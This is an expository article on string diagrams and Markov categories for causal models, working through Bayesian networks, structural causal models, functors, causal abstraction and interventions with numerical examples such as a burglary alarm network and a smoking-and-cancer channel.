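# String diagrams and Markov categories for causal models, interventions and abstraction

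## Causal graphs, probability channels and the rules of string diagrams

A causal model is a mathematical description of which variables in a system influence which others, and how. It is usually written as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, together with a probability table for every variable. Over roughly the last fifteen years, mathematicians and computer scientists have developed a way to write the same models as string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires stand for variables, with exact rules for when two diagrams are equal. The rules come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. A Markov category is a setting in which these rules hold for processes that involve chance.

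String diagrams have two main uses in causal inference. They represent an intervention, such as forcing a variable to take some value, as an edit to a diagram. They also express the claim that a simple model is an abstraction of a complicated one as an equation between diagrams, which one can try to prove or refute.

### A causal graph on three variables

Fong (2013), in *Causal Theories*, works through a full numerical example with three yes-or-no facts about a food: whether a certain person likes it (A), whether it is nutritious (B), and whether the person chooses to eat it (C). Liking a food and knowing that it is nutritious both influence the choice to eat it, and neither influences the other. The causal graph therefore has only two arrows, one from A to C and one from B to C. A and B are the direct causes, or parents, of C. A causal graph must contain no cycles, since a variable cannot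 cause itself, and such a graph is called a directed acyclic graph.

Each variable has one conditional table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. A and B have no parents, so a single number determines each of their tables. The person likes 60% of foods, and 40% of foods are nutritious. The table for C needs four columns.

| | liked, nutritious | liked, not nutritious | disliked, nutritious | disliked, not nutritious |
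|---|---|---|---|---|
| eats it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 |
| does not eat it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 |

Multiplying entries from the three tables gives the probability of any complete outcome. A food that the person likes and eats although it is not nutritious has probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. For variables X₁, …, Xₙ the general formula is

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | values of the parents of Xᵢ).

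A directed acyclic graph with one such table per variable is a causal Bayesian network. In this example, the graph constrains the joint distribution only slightly. An arbitrary distribution over eight outcomes has seven free parameters, while the three tables have six in total, because the graph requires A and B to be independent.

They can still become dependent for someone who knows C. With Fong's numbers, a food that the person eats is liked and nutritious with probability 0.5, liked but not nutritious with probability 0.375, nutritious but disliked with probability 0.125, and neither with probability 0. So about 57% of the liked foods that the person eats are nutritious, compared with all of the disliked ones. Liking has no influence on nutrition in the model, so the association comes entirely from looking only at foods that the person eats.

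Many authors define a causal Bayesian network as a graph plus a joint distribution that factorises along it, and then recover the tables as conditional probabilities. *Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) starts from the tables instead. The difference matters whenever some combination of causes never occurs. Suppose every food on the menu is nutritious. The joint distribution then leaves two of the four columns for C undetermined, but predicting what happens when the kitchen adds doughnuts requires those columns. In Lorenz and Tull's preferred definition, each table is a mechanism that describes how a variable responds to its causes, including combinations of causes that never occur in the data.

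A structural causal model replaces every table with a deterministic function of the parents and a noise variable, where the noise variables of different mechanisms are independent of one another. For C, the noise could be the roll of a fair eight-sided die. The person always eats food that is liked and nutritious, and never eats food that is neither. They eat liked food without nutritional value on rolls 1 to 4, and disliked nutritious food on rolls 1 to 3. Averaging over the die gives back the table above, since 4/8 = 0.5 and 3/8 = 0.375.

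But a different function gives the same table. It matches the original except that the person eats disliked nutritious food on rolls 6 to 8. Under the original function, a person who has just eaten a disliked nutritious food would always have eaten a liked food with no nutritional value on the same roll of the die, whereas under the altered function they never would have. A structural causal model therefore contains information that a causal Bayesian network lacks, and Lorenz and Tull describe the causal Bayesian network as the coarser notion, derived from the structural one. In either kind of model, an intervention replaces one or more mechanisms, for instance with a constant that forces a variable to a chosen value, and leaves the others unchanged.

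### Channels and two ways of combining them

A channel is a conditional probability distribution seen as a process that takes in a value and outputs a random value. When the sets of values are finite, a channel is a stochastic matrix, which is a table of non-negative numbers with one column per input value and one row per output value, where each column sums to 1. The table for C is a channel from pairs of values of A and B to values of C. A plain probability distribution is a channel with no input, so it has a single column, which for A is (0.6, 0.4).

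In *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018) use a two-by-two channel from smoking to cancer, with illustrative numbers.

| c | non-smoker | smoker |
|---|---|---|
| no cancer | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| cancer | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Now add an imaginary screening test, t, which comes out positive for 80% of people with cancer and for 10% of people without it.

| t | no cancer | cancer |
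|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| positive | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Sequential composition runs c and passes its output to t. A smoker can test positive by having no cancer and getting a false alarm, with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, or by having cancer and getting a correct result, with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The total probability that a smoker tests positive is 0.31. Computing all four entries this way is matrix multiplication, and the result is again a channel.

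| t ∘ c | non-smoker | smoker |
|---|---|---|
| negative | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| positive | 0.17 | 0.31 |

As a formula, for channels f from X to Y and g from Y to Z,

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) · f(y | x).

The composite correctly describes smokers' test results only if smoking affects the test through cancer alone. This assumption is easy to see in a string diagram because no wire runs directly from smoking to the test.

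Parallel composition places two channels side by side and lets them act independently. If c is applied to Ann and t to Bob, the inputs are pairs (Ann's smoking, Bob's cancer) and the outputs are pairs (Ann's cancer, Bob's test result). The combined channel is a four-by-four table, the Kronecker product of the two matrices, written c ⊗ t. Each of its entries is the product of an entry of c and an entry of t.

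| c ⊗ t | non-smoker, no cancer | non-smoker, cancer | smoker, no cancer | smoker, cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cancer, negative | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| no cancer, positive | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.56 |
| cancer, negative | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| cancer, positive | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The Kronecker product of channels without inputs is the joint distribution of independent variables. In the food example, the columns (0.6, 0.4) for A and (0.4, 0.6) for B combine to (0.24, 0.36, 0.16, 0.24), the probabilities of the four combinations of A and B.

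String diagrams represent both operations. A diagram runs from bottom to top, so a box has its input wires below and its output wires above. Stacking one box on another and joining the wires is sequential composition, and placing boxes side by side is parallel composition. A bare wire is the process that does nothing, and crossing two wires swaps them. A distribution is a box with no input wires.

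String diagrams are appealing partly because they build some algebraic laws into the notation. Given two pairs of boxes, f followed by g and f′ followed by g′, one can compose in sequence first and write (g ∘ f) ⊗ (g′ ∘ f′), or compose in parallel first and write (g ⊗ g′) ∘ (f ⊗ f′). These formulas describe the same matrix, but one has to cite a law to equate them, whereas both have the same drawing. *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (Cho and Jacobs, 2017) states the general theorem, which goes back to André Joyal and Ross Street. An equation between composites follows from the axioms for sequential and parallel composition if and only if the two drawings contain the same boxes connected in the same way. One may therefore stretch wires, or slide a box along its wire past its neighbours, without changing the process.

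The theorem concerns which equations follow from the axioms alone. Particular probability tables can satisfy further equations by numerical coincidence, so two diagrams with different connections may still evaluate to the same matrix.

### Copying and discarding

Drawing a causal model requires copying and discarding as well as sequential and parallel composition. In the food example, the value of A is both an input to the choice and an output that an observer records, so it must be copied. Copying is the channel from X to pairs of values of X that turns x into (x, x) with certainty. In each column x, its table has a 1 in row (x, x) and 0 everywhere else. Discarding is the channel that accepts any value and outputs nothing. Its table is a single row of ones. In drawings, copying is a dot where one wire splits into two, and discarding is a wire that ends.

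The two maps satisfy a short list of equations, each of which matches an expectation about copying information:

- Copying a value and discarding one of the copies is the same as leaving the value alone.
- The two copies are interchangeable, so crossing their wires changes nothing.
- To make three copies, one can copy either the left or the right output of the initial copy. The result is the same.
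- Copying a pair amounts to copying each member and regrouping the wires, and discarding a pair amounts to discarding each member.
- Running any channel and discarding its output is the same as discarding its input.

Among tables of non-negative numbers, only probability tables satisfy the last equation, because it requires each column to sum to 1. Multiplying a matrix by a row of ones adds up each column. For the smoking table this gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, which is again a row of ones, the discarding map on the input. Cho and Jacobs call processes that satisfy the equation "causal", a term from quantum foundations. This property is much weaker than being a causal mechanism in the sense of a causal graph, since every conditional probability table has it.

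The same arithmetic explains why discarding an output marginalises over it. When we discard the Y wire of a joint distribution over X and Y, the row of ones adds up all entries that share a value of X, which leaves the marginal distribution P(x) = Σ_y P(x, y).

Some facts about a model follow from these rules without arithmetic. In the diagram of the food model, the wires from the distributions for A and B are each copied. One copy of each goes into the box for C, and the other copies leave at the top alongside the C wire. Discarding the C wire shows how A and B behave when nobody observes the choice.

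1. The output of the C box goes straight to a discard, so the box vanishes and its two input wires end in discards instead.
2. Each of those wires is one copy of a pair. Discarding one copy leaves the other as a plain wire.
3. What remains is the distribution for A standing beside the distribution for B, with no connection between them.

Boxes side by side with no connection are independent, so A and B are independent. Adding the entries for "eats it" and "does not eat it" in the joint distribution confirms this, giving 0.24, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.24, the Kronecker product from before. The derivation used none of those numbers, so it holds for every choice of tables on this graph. It is the diagrammatic version of the familiar principle in causal inference that an unobserved effect carries no information about its causes.

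### Markov categories

A category consists of objects and processes between them. Two processes compose in sequence whenever the output of one matches the input of the next. In a symmetric monoidal category, processes can also compose in parallel, and wires can cross. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels, conditional independence and theorems*, defines a Markov category, without reference to numbers or probabilities, as a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has a copying map and a discarding map that satisfy the equations listed above.

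The main example is FStoch. Its objects are finite sets, its processes are stochastic matrices, and its operations are the matrix product, the Kronecker product and the copy and discard tables just described. Lorenz and Tull call it FStoch, Fritz calls it FinStoch, and Jacobs and colleagues call it Stoch. Other authors reserve Stoch for a larger category that also contains continuous variables. Dropping the requirement that running a channel and discarding its output equals discarding the input gives a copy-discard category, or cd-category. Tables of arbitrary non-negative numbers form one, and Lorenz and Tull calculate in it when they need to condition on an observation, because conditioning naturally produces an unnormalised table as an intermediate step.

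The definition is abstract, so the same diagrams can also describe processes other than probability tables. In one of Fritz's examples, a table entry is 1 if the output is possible for that input and 0 if it is not, and each input has at least one possible output. In another, the variables are Gaussian, and a process with one input and one output has the form y = mx + noise, where the noise has mean s and variance v. Following it with a process of slope n, noise mean t and noise variance w gives slope nm, noise mean ns + t and noise variance n²v + w. Copying and discarding obey the same rules here, even without tables. The three-step derivation about the food model therefore also proves that two independent Gaussian causes of a common effect stay independent when nobody observes the effect.

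A Markov category of interest differs from the category of ordinary functions because it can represent correlation. A function into pairs (x, y) is just a function into X together with a function into Y, but a joint distribution contains more than its two marginals, because many joint distributions share the same marginals. For example, two fair coins that always agree have the same marginals as two independent fair coins.

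### Functions commute with copying and coin flips do not

The equations allow discarding to move past any channel. The same rule is deliberately left out for copying, because it fails for a coin flip. Copying the result of one fair flip gives heads-heads or tails-tails, each with probability 1/2. If the copying comes before the flip, there is nothing to copy, since a coin flip has no input. The result is then two separate flips, which give heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails with probability 1/4 each.

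For an ordinary function, copying the input and applying the function to each copy gives the same result as applying the function once and copying the output. For example, if the function swaps yes and no, both orders turn "yes" into (no, no).

A channel is deterministic if copying its output always gives the same result as running it separately on two copies of its input. In FStoch the deterministic channels are exactly the ordinary functions. Running a channel f separately on two copies of x gives y both times with probability f(y | x)², while running it once and copying the output gives (y, y) with probability f(y | x). These are equal only if f(y | x) is 0 or 1, and since each column of the channel's table sums to 1, each input then has exactly one output. The smoking channel is not deterministic, because copying one smoker's diagnosis gives "cancer, cancer" with probability 0.3, while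 running the channel separately on two copies of "smoker" gives it with probability 0.09. Fritz describes determinism as a variable being independent of itself.

So when a variable in a causal model has two effects, the diagram must show its mechanism once, with a copied output wire, unless the mechanism is deterministic. Two copies of a random mechanism, one for each effect, would give the effects separate draws of their common cause and so destroy the correlation between them.

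Determinism also connects causal Bayesian networks to structural causal models. In FStoch, every channel equals a deterministic function with an extra input drawn from a noise distribution. The eight-sided die supplied this noise for the choice of food. Fritz calls the property randomness pushback and treats it as an additional axiom, because a Markov category need not have it. Replacing every mechanism of a causal Bayesian network in this way, with separate noise for each box, turns the network into a structural causal model. The die example also shows that there is more than one way to do this.

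### Functors, natural transformations and abstraction

A functor maps each object of one category to an object of another, and each process to a process. It sends a composite to the composite of the images and a bare wire to a bare wire. A functor between Markov categories must also preserve parallel composition and copying, and it then preserves discarding automatically. One such functor turns each function between finite sets into its table of zeros and ones. It sends the function that swaps yes and no to the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Applying the function twice gives back the original value, and multiplying the matrix by itself gives the identity matrix, as the definition requires. A causal model is also a functor, which assigns channels to the abstract diagrams that a causal graph generates.

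A natural transformation compares two functors F and G that start from the same category. It consists of one map τ for each type of wire, and these maps must be able to slide past every box. For a box f from X to Y the condition is

τ_Y ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ τ_X.

For example, take a diagram with a single box from smoking to cancer and two interpretations of it. G assigns the two-column table c above. F assigns a more detailed table that distinguishes non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers, with cancer probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. Let τ merge light and heavy smokers into "smoker" on the smoking wire and change nothing on the cancer wire. Merging the groups and then applying the coarse table gives the same three probabilities as the detailed table, so the maps slide past the box and the condition holds.

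If the detailed probabilities are instead 0.2 for light smokers and 0.4 for heavy smokers, no coarse table can match both, because merging the groups into "smoker" gives them the same probability. If half of all smokers are light smokers, a coarse figure of 0.3 is still correct on average across all smokers, but it becomes wrong when the mix changes, for instance under a policy that persuades heavy smokers to cut down.

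Informally, a coarse causal model abstracts a detailed one when both give the same results after detailed values are translated into coarse ones. Formal definitions express this agreement as a consistency equation. Whether a model counts as an abstraction depends on which questions the two models must agree on. In the second smoking example, the models give the same results for one population under observation but different results after a change in smoking habits, which is usually the question of interest for a causal model.

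### Early history

The idea of treating conditional probabilities as processes in a category is older than causal graphs. William Lawvere described the category of measurable spaces and probabilistic maps in an unpublished manuscript in the early 1960s, and Michèle Giry developed it in a 1982 paper. The Soviet statistician Nikolai Čencov independently studied the same category as a category of statistical decisions. Bayesian networks came from machine-learning research in the 1980s, above all Judea Pearl's. The two lines of research had little contact for some decades.

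Fong connected them in his 2012 Oxford master's thesis, *Causal Theories*. Building on Bob Coecke and Robert Spekkens's use of string diagrams to depict Bayesian inference, he turned the graph of a Bayesian network into a category and used a functor to supply the probability tables separately. His models specify a particular factorisation of the joint distribution, whereas the usual definition of a Bayesian network requires only that a suitable factorisation exist. Fong pointed out this difference, and later authors kept it.

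Cho and Jacobs then set out the copy and discard equations as a general framework and used it to study disintegration, the extraction of a marginal distribution and a channel from a joint distribution. In the food example, disintegration starts from the eight joint probabilities and recovers entries such as 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375, the chance that the person eats a disliked but nutritious food. Finite sets require only division. With continuous variables, the channel may not exist, and when it does, the joint distribution determines it only up to events of probability zero. Cho and Jacobs also gave diagrammatic proofs of the standard rules for reasoning about conditional independence.

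Fritz named these categories "Markov categories" in a paper that appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in a journal in 2020. He credited earlier versions of the idea to Peter Golubtsov and to Cho and Jacobs. He wanted to do statistics from the axioms alone, and he proved abstract forms of several classical theorems, including Basu's theorem on when two summaries of a data set are independent. He called string diagrams convenient but placed the framework's main value in its generality and conceptual clarity, whatever the notation. He expected some of his definitions to change.

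Neither of these two papers is mainly about causation. Jacobs and colleagues brought interventions into the diagrams in 2018 by cutting a variable's wire off from its causes. Lorenz and Tull found the work up to 2023 promising but fragmented. They rewrote most of the standard causal model framework, from structural causal models to counterfactuals, in a single diagrammatic notation.

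## Writing a causal model as a diagram and a functor

A mechanical procedure turns any causal graph into a string diagram. Lorenz and Tull state it for graphs with observed variables and latent ones, which influence other variables but are not recorded.

1. Give each variable its own type of wire.
2. Draw one box per variable, with an input wire for each direct cause and a single output wire for the variable itself. A variable without causes gets a box without inputs.
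3. Copy the output wire once for every variable that it directly influences, and once more if the variable is observed. If this makes zero copies, discard the wire.
4. Plug the copies into the boxes that need them, and run the extra copies of observed variables to the top of the page.

Since the graph has no cycles, one can always arrange the boxes so that every wire runs upwards.

### A five-variable example

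*An Algebraic Approach to Moralisation and Triangulation of Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Lorenzin and Zanasi, 2025) uses a small network in which a burglary (B) or an earthquake (E) can set off an alarm (A), and the radio (R) reliably reports earthquakes. A fifth variable (N) represents a neighbour who may phone when the alarm rings. Suppose the householder eventually learns the value of every variable except E.

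| variable | direct causes | needed by | observed | copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | none | A | yes | 2 |
| E | none | A, R | no | 2 |
| A | B, E | N | yes | 2 |
| R | E | none | yes | 1 |
| N | A | none | yes | 1 |

In the drawing below, lower-case letters in brackets are boxes and each "o" is a copy.

```
  B       A     N       R
  |       |     |       |
  |       |    [n]     [r]
  |       |     |       |
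  |       +--o--+       |
  |          |          |
  |         [a]         |
  |         | |         |
  +----o----+ +----o----+
       |           |
      [b]         [e]
```

To read off the distribution, write one factor for each box, use the same letter for all copies of a wire, and sum over every variable whose wire does not reach the top:

P(b, a, n, r) = Σ_e P(b) · P(e) · P(a | b, e) · P(n | a) · P(r | e).

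Suppose burglaries have probability 0.1 and earthquakes 0.2. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.9 for a burglary alone, 0.3 for an earthquake alone and 0 otherwise. The neighbour phones half the time when the alarm rings and never when it is silent. Then the probability of no burglary, a ringing alarm, a phone call and a radio report is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.027. The other term in the sum, for no earthquake, is zero. If the householder also observed the earthquake, its wire would have a third copy running to the top and the sum would disappear.

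Lorenz and Tull call such drawings network diagrams. Every box has exactly one output, and wires have the same label only if they are copies of one another. A label appears at most once at the top and at most once among the inputs of any box. One can recover the graph from the drawing by making a vertex for each box and an arrow for each input, so network diagrams without inputs correspond exactly to directed acyclic graphs with a chosen set of observed variables.

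The drawing also makes conditional independence easier to see. *Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories* (Fritz and Liang, 2022) gives a test in which one discards the outputs that are not of interest, simplifies the diagram, removes the wires being conditioned on, and checks whether the result is disconnected. Removing the A wire disconnects N from R, so the phone call carries no further information about the radio report once the alarm's state is known. B and R remain connected through the box for A, which is correct because a ringing alarm without a burglary points to an earthquake. The usual graphical test, d-separation, gives the same answers but uses a more complicated rule about paths.

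### Common errors

The most serious error is to repeat a box where its output should be copied. As with the coin flips described earlier, this gives separate draws instead of copies. Two witnesses to a single toss of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 should always agree, but if the diagram has a separate coin box for each witness, they agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. In the alarm network, an alarm with neither a burglary nor a radio report has probability zero, but drawing the earthquake box twice would make it 0.9 × (0.2 × 0.3) × 0.8 = 0.0432.

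A repeated box means that the same mechanism operates twice, independently. For example, two tosses of one coin are two boxes with the same name. Lorenz and Tull's labelling rule requires the boxes' output wires to have different labels, since the two outcomes are different variables. Fritz and Liang count the ability to repeat a box as an advantage over ordinary causal graphs, which need an extra annotation to show that a mechanism is repeated.

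Other errors are also easy to make:

- **Forgetting the extra copy of an observed variable.** If the A wire runs only into the neighbour's box, the diagram describes a householder who never learns whether the alarm rang.
- **Swapping the inputs of a box.** Exchanging B and E at the alarm box changes the probability of an alarm after a burglary alone from 0.9 to 0.3. Both wires carry yes-or-no values, so the sizes of the matrices still match. Lorenzin and Zanasi avoid the ambiguity by fixing an order on the variables in advance.
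- **Treating a wire as proof of influence.** A box may ignore one of its inputs.

### The free Markov category of a graph

The drawing contains no numbers. It belongs to the free Markov category of the graph, which is built from the graph alone. The objects of this category are lists of variables, such as (B, E) or the empty list. Its morphisms, or processes, are all the diagrams built from the graph's boxes by sequential and parallel composition, crossing, copying and discarding. Two diagrams are the same morphism if the rules for Markov categories turn one into the other.

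To decide whether two diagrams are equal, Fritz and Liang repeatedly delete any box whose outputs are all discarded. Each deletion leaves fewer boxes, so the process stops, and the order of deletions does not affect the result. The two diagrams are equal if their reduced forms have the same boxes with the same connections. For example, if nobody listens to the radio, the box for R is deleted and the wire from the earthquake goes only to the alarm.

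The whole network diagram is one of infinitely many morphisms in this category. It goes from the empty list to (B, A, N, R). The alarm box on its own is a morphism from (B, E) to A. Copying an A wire into two neighbour boxes gives a morphism from A to (N, N), which describes two neighbours with the same habits who decide independently.

A causal model is a functor that assigns a set of values to each variable and a channel to each of these diagrams. With the numbers above, it assigns the diagram with two neighbours a channel in which both neighbours phone with probability 0.25 when the alarm rings. The network diagram is a morphism in the source category, and the functor maps it to its joint distribution, which is a morphism in the target category.

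### Bayesian networks correspond to functors

Jacobs and colleagues prove that Bayesian networks on a directed acyclic graph G correspond one to one to structure-preserving functors from the free category of G to FStoch. Here, as in Lorenz and Tull's definition, the tables themselves define the network. The proof is short:

1. **From a network to a functor.** Send each variable to its set of values and each box to its table. Every other diagram consists of boxes, copies, discards and crossings, so preservation of structure determines its channel. Equal diagrams get equal channels, because every rule used to rewrite diagrams also holds for stochastic matrices.
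2. **From a functor to a network.** Look up the set assigned to each variable and the matrix assigned to each box. The matrix has one column for every combination of the parents' values, and each column sums to 1, so it is a table of the required kind.
3. **The two constructions undo each other.** Starting from a network, one gets the original tables back. Starting from a functor, one gets a functor that agrees with it on every wire and box, and therefore on every diagram.

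Jacobs and colleagues' version of the free category also contains a uniform distribution for each variable, which they use for interventions. Lorenzin and Zanasi restate the result with only copying and discarding. Neither version includes the rule that a box can be deleted if its output is discarded, but the rule holds for every stochastic matrix. By Fritz and Liang's theorem on free Markov categories, adding the rule to the source category therefore does not change the set of functors.

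The result is nearly a tautology, since a functor from a free category is a choice of values for its generators. It is useful because it separates operations on the graph from the tables, so an operation defined once on boxes and wires applies to every choice of tables. Lorenzin and Zanasi, for instance, describe the standard conversions between directed and undirected graphical models as changes to the source category followed by the original functor.

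### What the resulting matrix leaves out

Evaluating a network diagram with no inputs gives a single column of probabilities. Jacobs and colleagues stress that they use "string diagram of stochastic matrices" to mean both the result and its decomposition into parts.

The column alone does not determine the direction of influence. In the example, the alarm rings with probability 0.145, so the alarm and the phone call occur together with probability 0.0725, the alarm occurs alone with probability 0.0725, and neither occurs with probability 0.855. A diagram in which the call influences the alarm gives the same probabilities if the neighbour phones with probability 0.0725, a call always sets off the alarm, and the alarm rings with probability about 0.078 when there is no call. If someone cuts the phone line, the alarm still rings with probability 0.145 in the first diagram, but with probability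 about 0.078 in the second.

The joint distribution also does not determine the table entries for causes that never occur, as in the earlier example of the menu with only nutritious food. Lorenzin and Zanasi give a family of models in which A takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and influences a yes-or-no variable B. The probability of "yes" is 0.5 when A is 0 or 1, and p when A is 2. Every p between 0 and 1 gives the same joint distribution but a different functor. These differences are a nuisance when studying conditional independence, so they also define "irredundant" networks, which are joint distributions that factorise through at least one functor. This definition is too coarse for a causal model, where someone might force A to be 2.

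The decomposition also has fewer free parameters. If all five variables of the alarm network are observed, the joint distribution has 32 entries and 31 free parameters, while the separate tables have 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 free parameters in total.

### Open models

So far every variable has had a mechanism. Lorenz and Tull define an open causal model as one in which some variables are inputs, with no mechanism and no probability distribution. Its network diagram has wires entering at the bottom, and it evaluates to a channel from inputs to outputs. If we delete the box for burglary and leave its wire as an input, the alarm network becomes

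P(a, n, r | b) = Σ_e P(e) · P(a | b, e) · P(n | a) · P(r | e).

Without a burglary, the probability of an alarm, a call and a radio report is now 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.03. Multiplying this by the 0.9 probability of no burglary gives 0.027, as before. When a variable is both an input and an output, its wire is also copied to the top.

Open models are useful when someone controls a quantity, or when its distribution lies outside the model. Fritz and Liang mention experiments on Bell's theorem in quantum physics, where the experimenters choose the measurement settings. Open models can also be composed. For example, one model could take B as input and output A and R, and a second could take A as input and output A and N. Connecting the first model's A output to the second model's input, with the R wire running alongside, gives the open alarm model without its B output. The composite has the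 mechanisms of both parts. Deleting the box of a variable that does have causes is a form of intervention, which the next section uses.

### Structural causal models as diagrams

In a structural causal model, each variable's box is a deterministic function with an extra input wire from its own noise box. The alarm network then has ten boxes, five for functions and five for noise distributions. Combining a function and its noise box into one box gives back the original table, just as averaging over the die did for the choice of food.

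A structural causal model is a special case of a causal model on a larger graph with latent noise variables. Each noise wire goes to only one function. If two mechanisms depend on the same source of randomness, such as a power supply that can fail, that source is a common cause and needs its own variable.

The deterministic form also explains why network diagrams have only single-output boxes. A function with two outputs is a pair of functions, unlike a random channel, whose outputs may be correlated. Lorenz and Tull point out that single-output boxes are therefore enough if mechanisms are ultimately functions. Fritz and Liang allow several outputs, which is convenient for leaving the source of the correlation unmodelled.

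Noise can also hide an influence. Suppose a neighbour flips a fair coin and phones if it shows heads and the alarm is ringing, or if it shows tails and the alarm is silent. Switching the alarm on or off would always change her decision. But she phones with probability 0.5 whether or not the alarm is ringing, so both columns of her table are the same. For this reason, Lorenz and Tull allow causal models in which a table does not depend on one of its inputs.

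### Choosing the target category

The same free category can have functors into many different Markov categories. *Causal models in string diagrams* and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) both define causal models at this level of generality. Fritz and Liang list several advantages of diagrams over ordinary causal graphs, such as built-in latent variables and inputs, but concede that most are notational. They regard the freedom to change the target category as a substantive advantage, though one of Markov categories in general rather than of causal models in particular.

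Targets differ in whether they have conditionals. *Bayesian Networks, Markov Networks, Moralisation, Triangulation* (2025) defines this property for a process f from A to pairs (X, Y). It requires a process g from (A, X) to Y such that generating X by f, copying it and feeding one copy to g reproduces f. For finite sets this is the equation

f(x, y | a) = f(x | a) · g(y | a, x).

One needs conditionals to recover tables from a joint distribution, but not to define a model or to compute its output.

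| target | conditionals | uniform distribution | copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| finite sets and stochastic matrices | yes | yes, 1/n for each of n values | yes |
| general measurable spaces | not always | not in general | yes |
| Gaussian maps | yes | no | yes |
| plain functions | yes, trivially | no | yes, and every box commutes with it |
| quantum processes | not in this form | yes, for finite-dimensional systems | no |

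In finite sets, g(y | a, x) is arbitrary wherever f(x | a) is zero. In *Compositional Inference for Bayesian Networks and Causality*, Jacobs, Széles and Stein (2025) prefer to leave such columns at zero to avoid inventing information. This makes g a partial channel, whose columns may sum to less than 1, so it lies outside FStoch.

General measurable spaces allow continuous variables such as temperature or income. Conditionals can fail to exist on some of these spaces, so most work in this setting uses standard Borel spaces, where they always exist. Standard Borel spaces include the real numbers and all finite sets. The real line has no uniform distribution, so an operation that replaces a mechanism with a uniform distribution must use another distribution there or leave the wire open.

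Gaussian maps are much more restrictive. Every mechanism must be linear with Gaussian noise, so they can't represent the alarm network accurately. But calculations with them reduce to operations on a few matrices. For example, if X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y is X plus independent noise of variance 1, then the conditional for X given Y = y is y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2, which is again a Gaussian map.

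If the functor's target is a category of plain functions, the model has no randomness. A model without inputs then just assigns one value to each variable, so the interesting models are open models, which have inputs. A trained neural network with fixed weights is an example.

The free Markov category of a graph usually has no conditionals. For the graph with a single arrow from A to N, the only diagram from N to A discards N and generates a fresh A, so it cannot reproduce the correlation between them. Bayes' rule therefore applies to the tables in the target category, but not in general to the causal diagram. Fritz and Liang leave open exactly which free Markov categories have conditionals.

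Quantum processes require a change to the source category as well. The no-cloning theorem rules out a process that copies an arbitrary quantum state, so a diagram in which one variable has two effects has no direct quantum interpretation, although discarding is still possible. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) therefore defines a broader class of models, which includes quantum circuits, whose diagrams need only composition, crossing and discarding.

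## Intervening by editing the diagram

An intervention changes how a variable gets its value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. We need to know the mechanisms to predict the result, because the joint distribution does not determine them, as the example of the cut phone line showed.

### One distribution, two answers

Suppose two variables A and B each have values 0 and 1, with P(0,0) = P(1,1) = 0.4 and P(0,1) = P(1,0) = 0.1. At least two causal diagrams produce this distribution. In the diagram A → B, a fair coin sets A, and B then matches A with probability 0.8. The diagram B → A contains the same matrices, but the coin sets B, and A then matches B with probability 0.8.

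Suppose someone forces A to be 1. Under A → B, the box for B receives 1 as input, so B is 1 with probability 0.8. Under B → A, the intervention overrides the box for A but doesn't affect the coin for B, so B is 1 with probability 0.5. If we only observe that A is 1, the probability that B is 1 is 0.8 in both cases.

Therefore, no function of the joint distribution can compute the effect of an intervention, because it would have to return both 0.8 and 0.5 for the same four probabilities. An intervention has to act on the diagram before the functor turns it into a matrix.

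Diagrams also show which variables can influence which. Yin and Zhang (2022) show in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-Calculus* that the free Markov category of a graph contains a diagram connecting an input variable to an output variable only if the graph has a directed path from the input to the output.

Fong claimed this result earlier, but Yin and Zhang point out that it depends on being able to delete a box whose output is discarded, a rule Fong did not impose. In the food model, for example, one can feed the nutrition wire and one copy of the liking wire into the choice box, discard the choice, and keep the other copy of liking. Without the deletion rule, this is a connected diagram from nutrition to liking, although neither influences the other.

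### Cutting a variable

Jacobs and colleagues define an intervention as a functor called cut, which replaces a variable's mechanism with a uniformly random value. For a variable A, the functor cut_A does the following:

- It sends every wire to itself.
- It sends the box for A to a diagram that discards all of the box's inputs and generates a uniformly random value of A.
- It sends every other box to itself.

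These choices determine a functor from the free category to itself, because the replacement for the A box has the same input and output wires as the original. Cutting two diagrams and then joining them gives the same result as joining them and then cutting. The replacement must be a diagram in the category, which is why Jacobs and colleagues include uniform distributions in their syntax.

The functor is idempotent, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. The first cut leaves no A boxes to replace, and the functor preserves the discards and uniform distributions that took their place.

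Applying cut_A and then the model's functor gives a new Bayesian network on the same graph. If A has n values, every entry in A's new table is 1/n. In the alarm network, cutting the alarm raises the probability that it rings from 0.145 to 0.5, and the probability that the neighbour phones from 0.0725 to 0.25. The probability of a burglary given a ringing alarm falls from about 0.63 to 0.1, which is the overall probability of a burglary.

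An operation on matrices could not make this edit, because two variables with the same table have the same matrix in FStoch, and a rule that replaced one matrix would also replace the other. The syntax distinguishes their boxes by name.

Cutting corresponds to a randomised trial. In Jacobs and colleagues' example, a tobacco company argues that a hidden factor, such as a genetic condition or stressful work, causes both smoking and cancer. A trial that assigned smoking at random would cut the wire from the hidden factor to smoking. If smoking and cancer were still correlated, smoking would have to be the cause.

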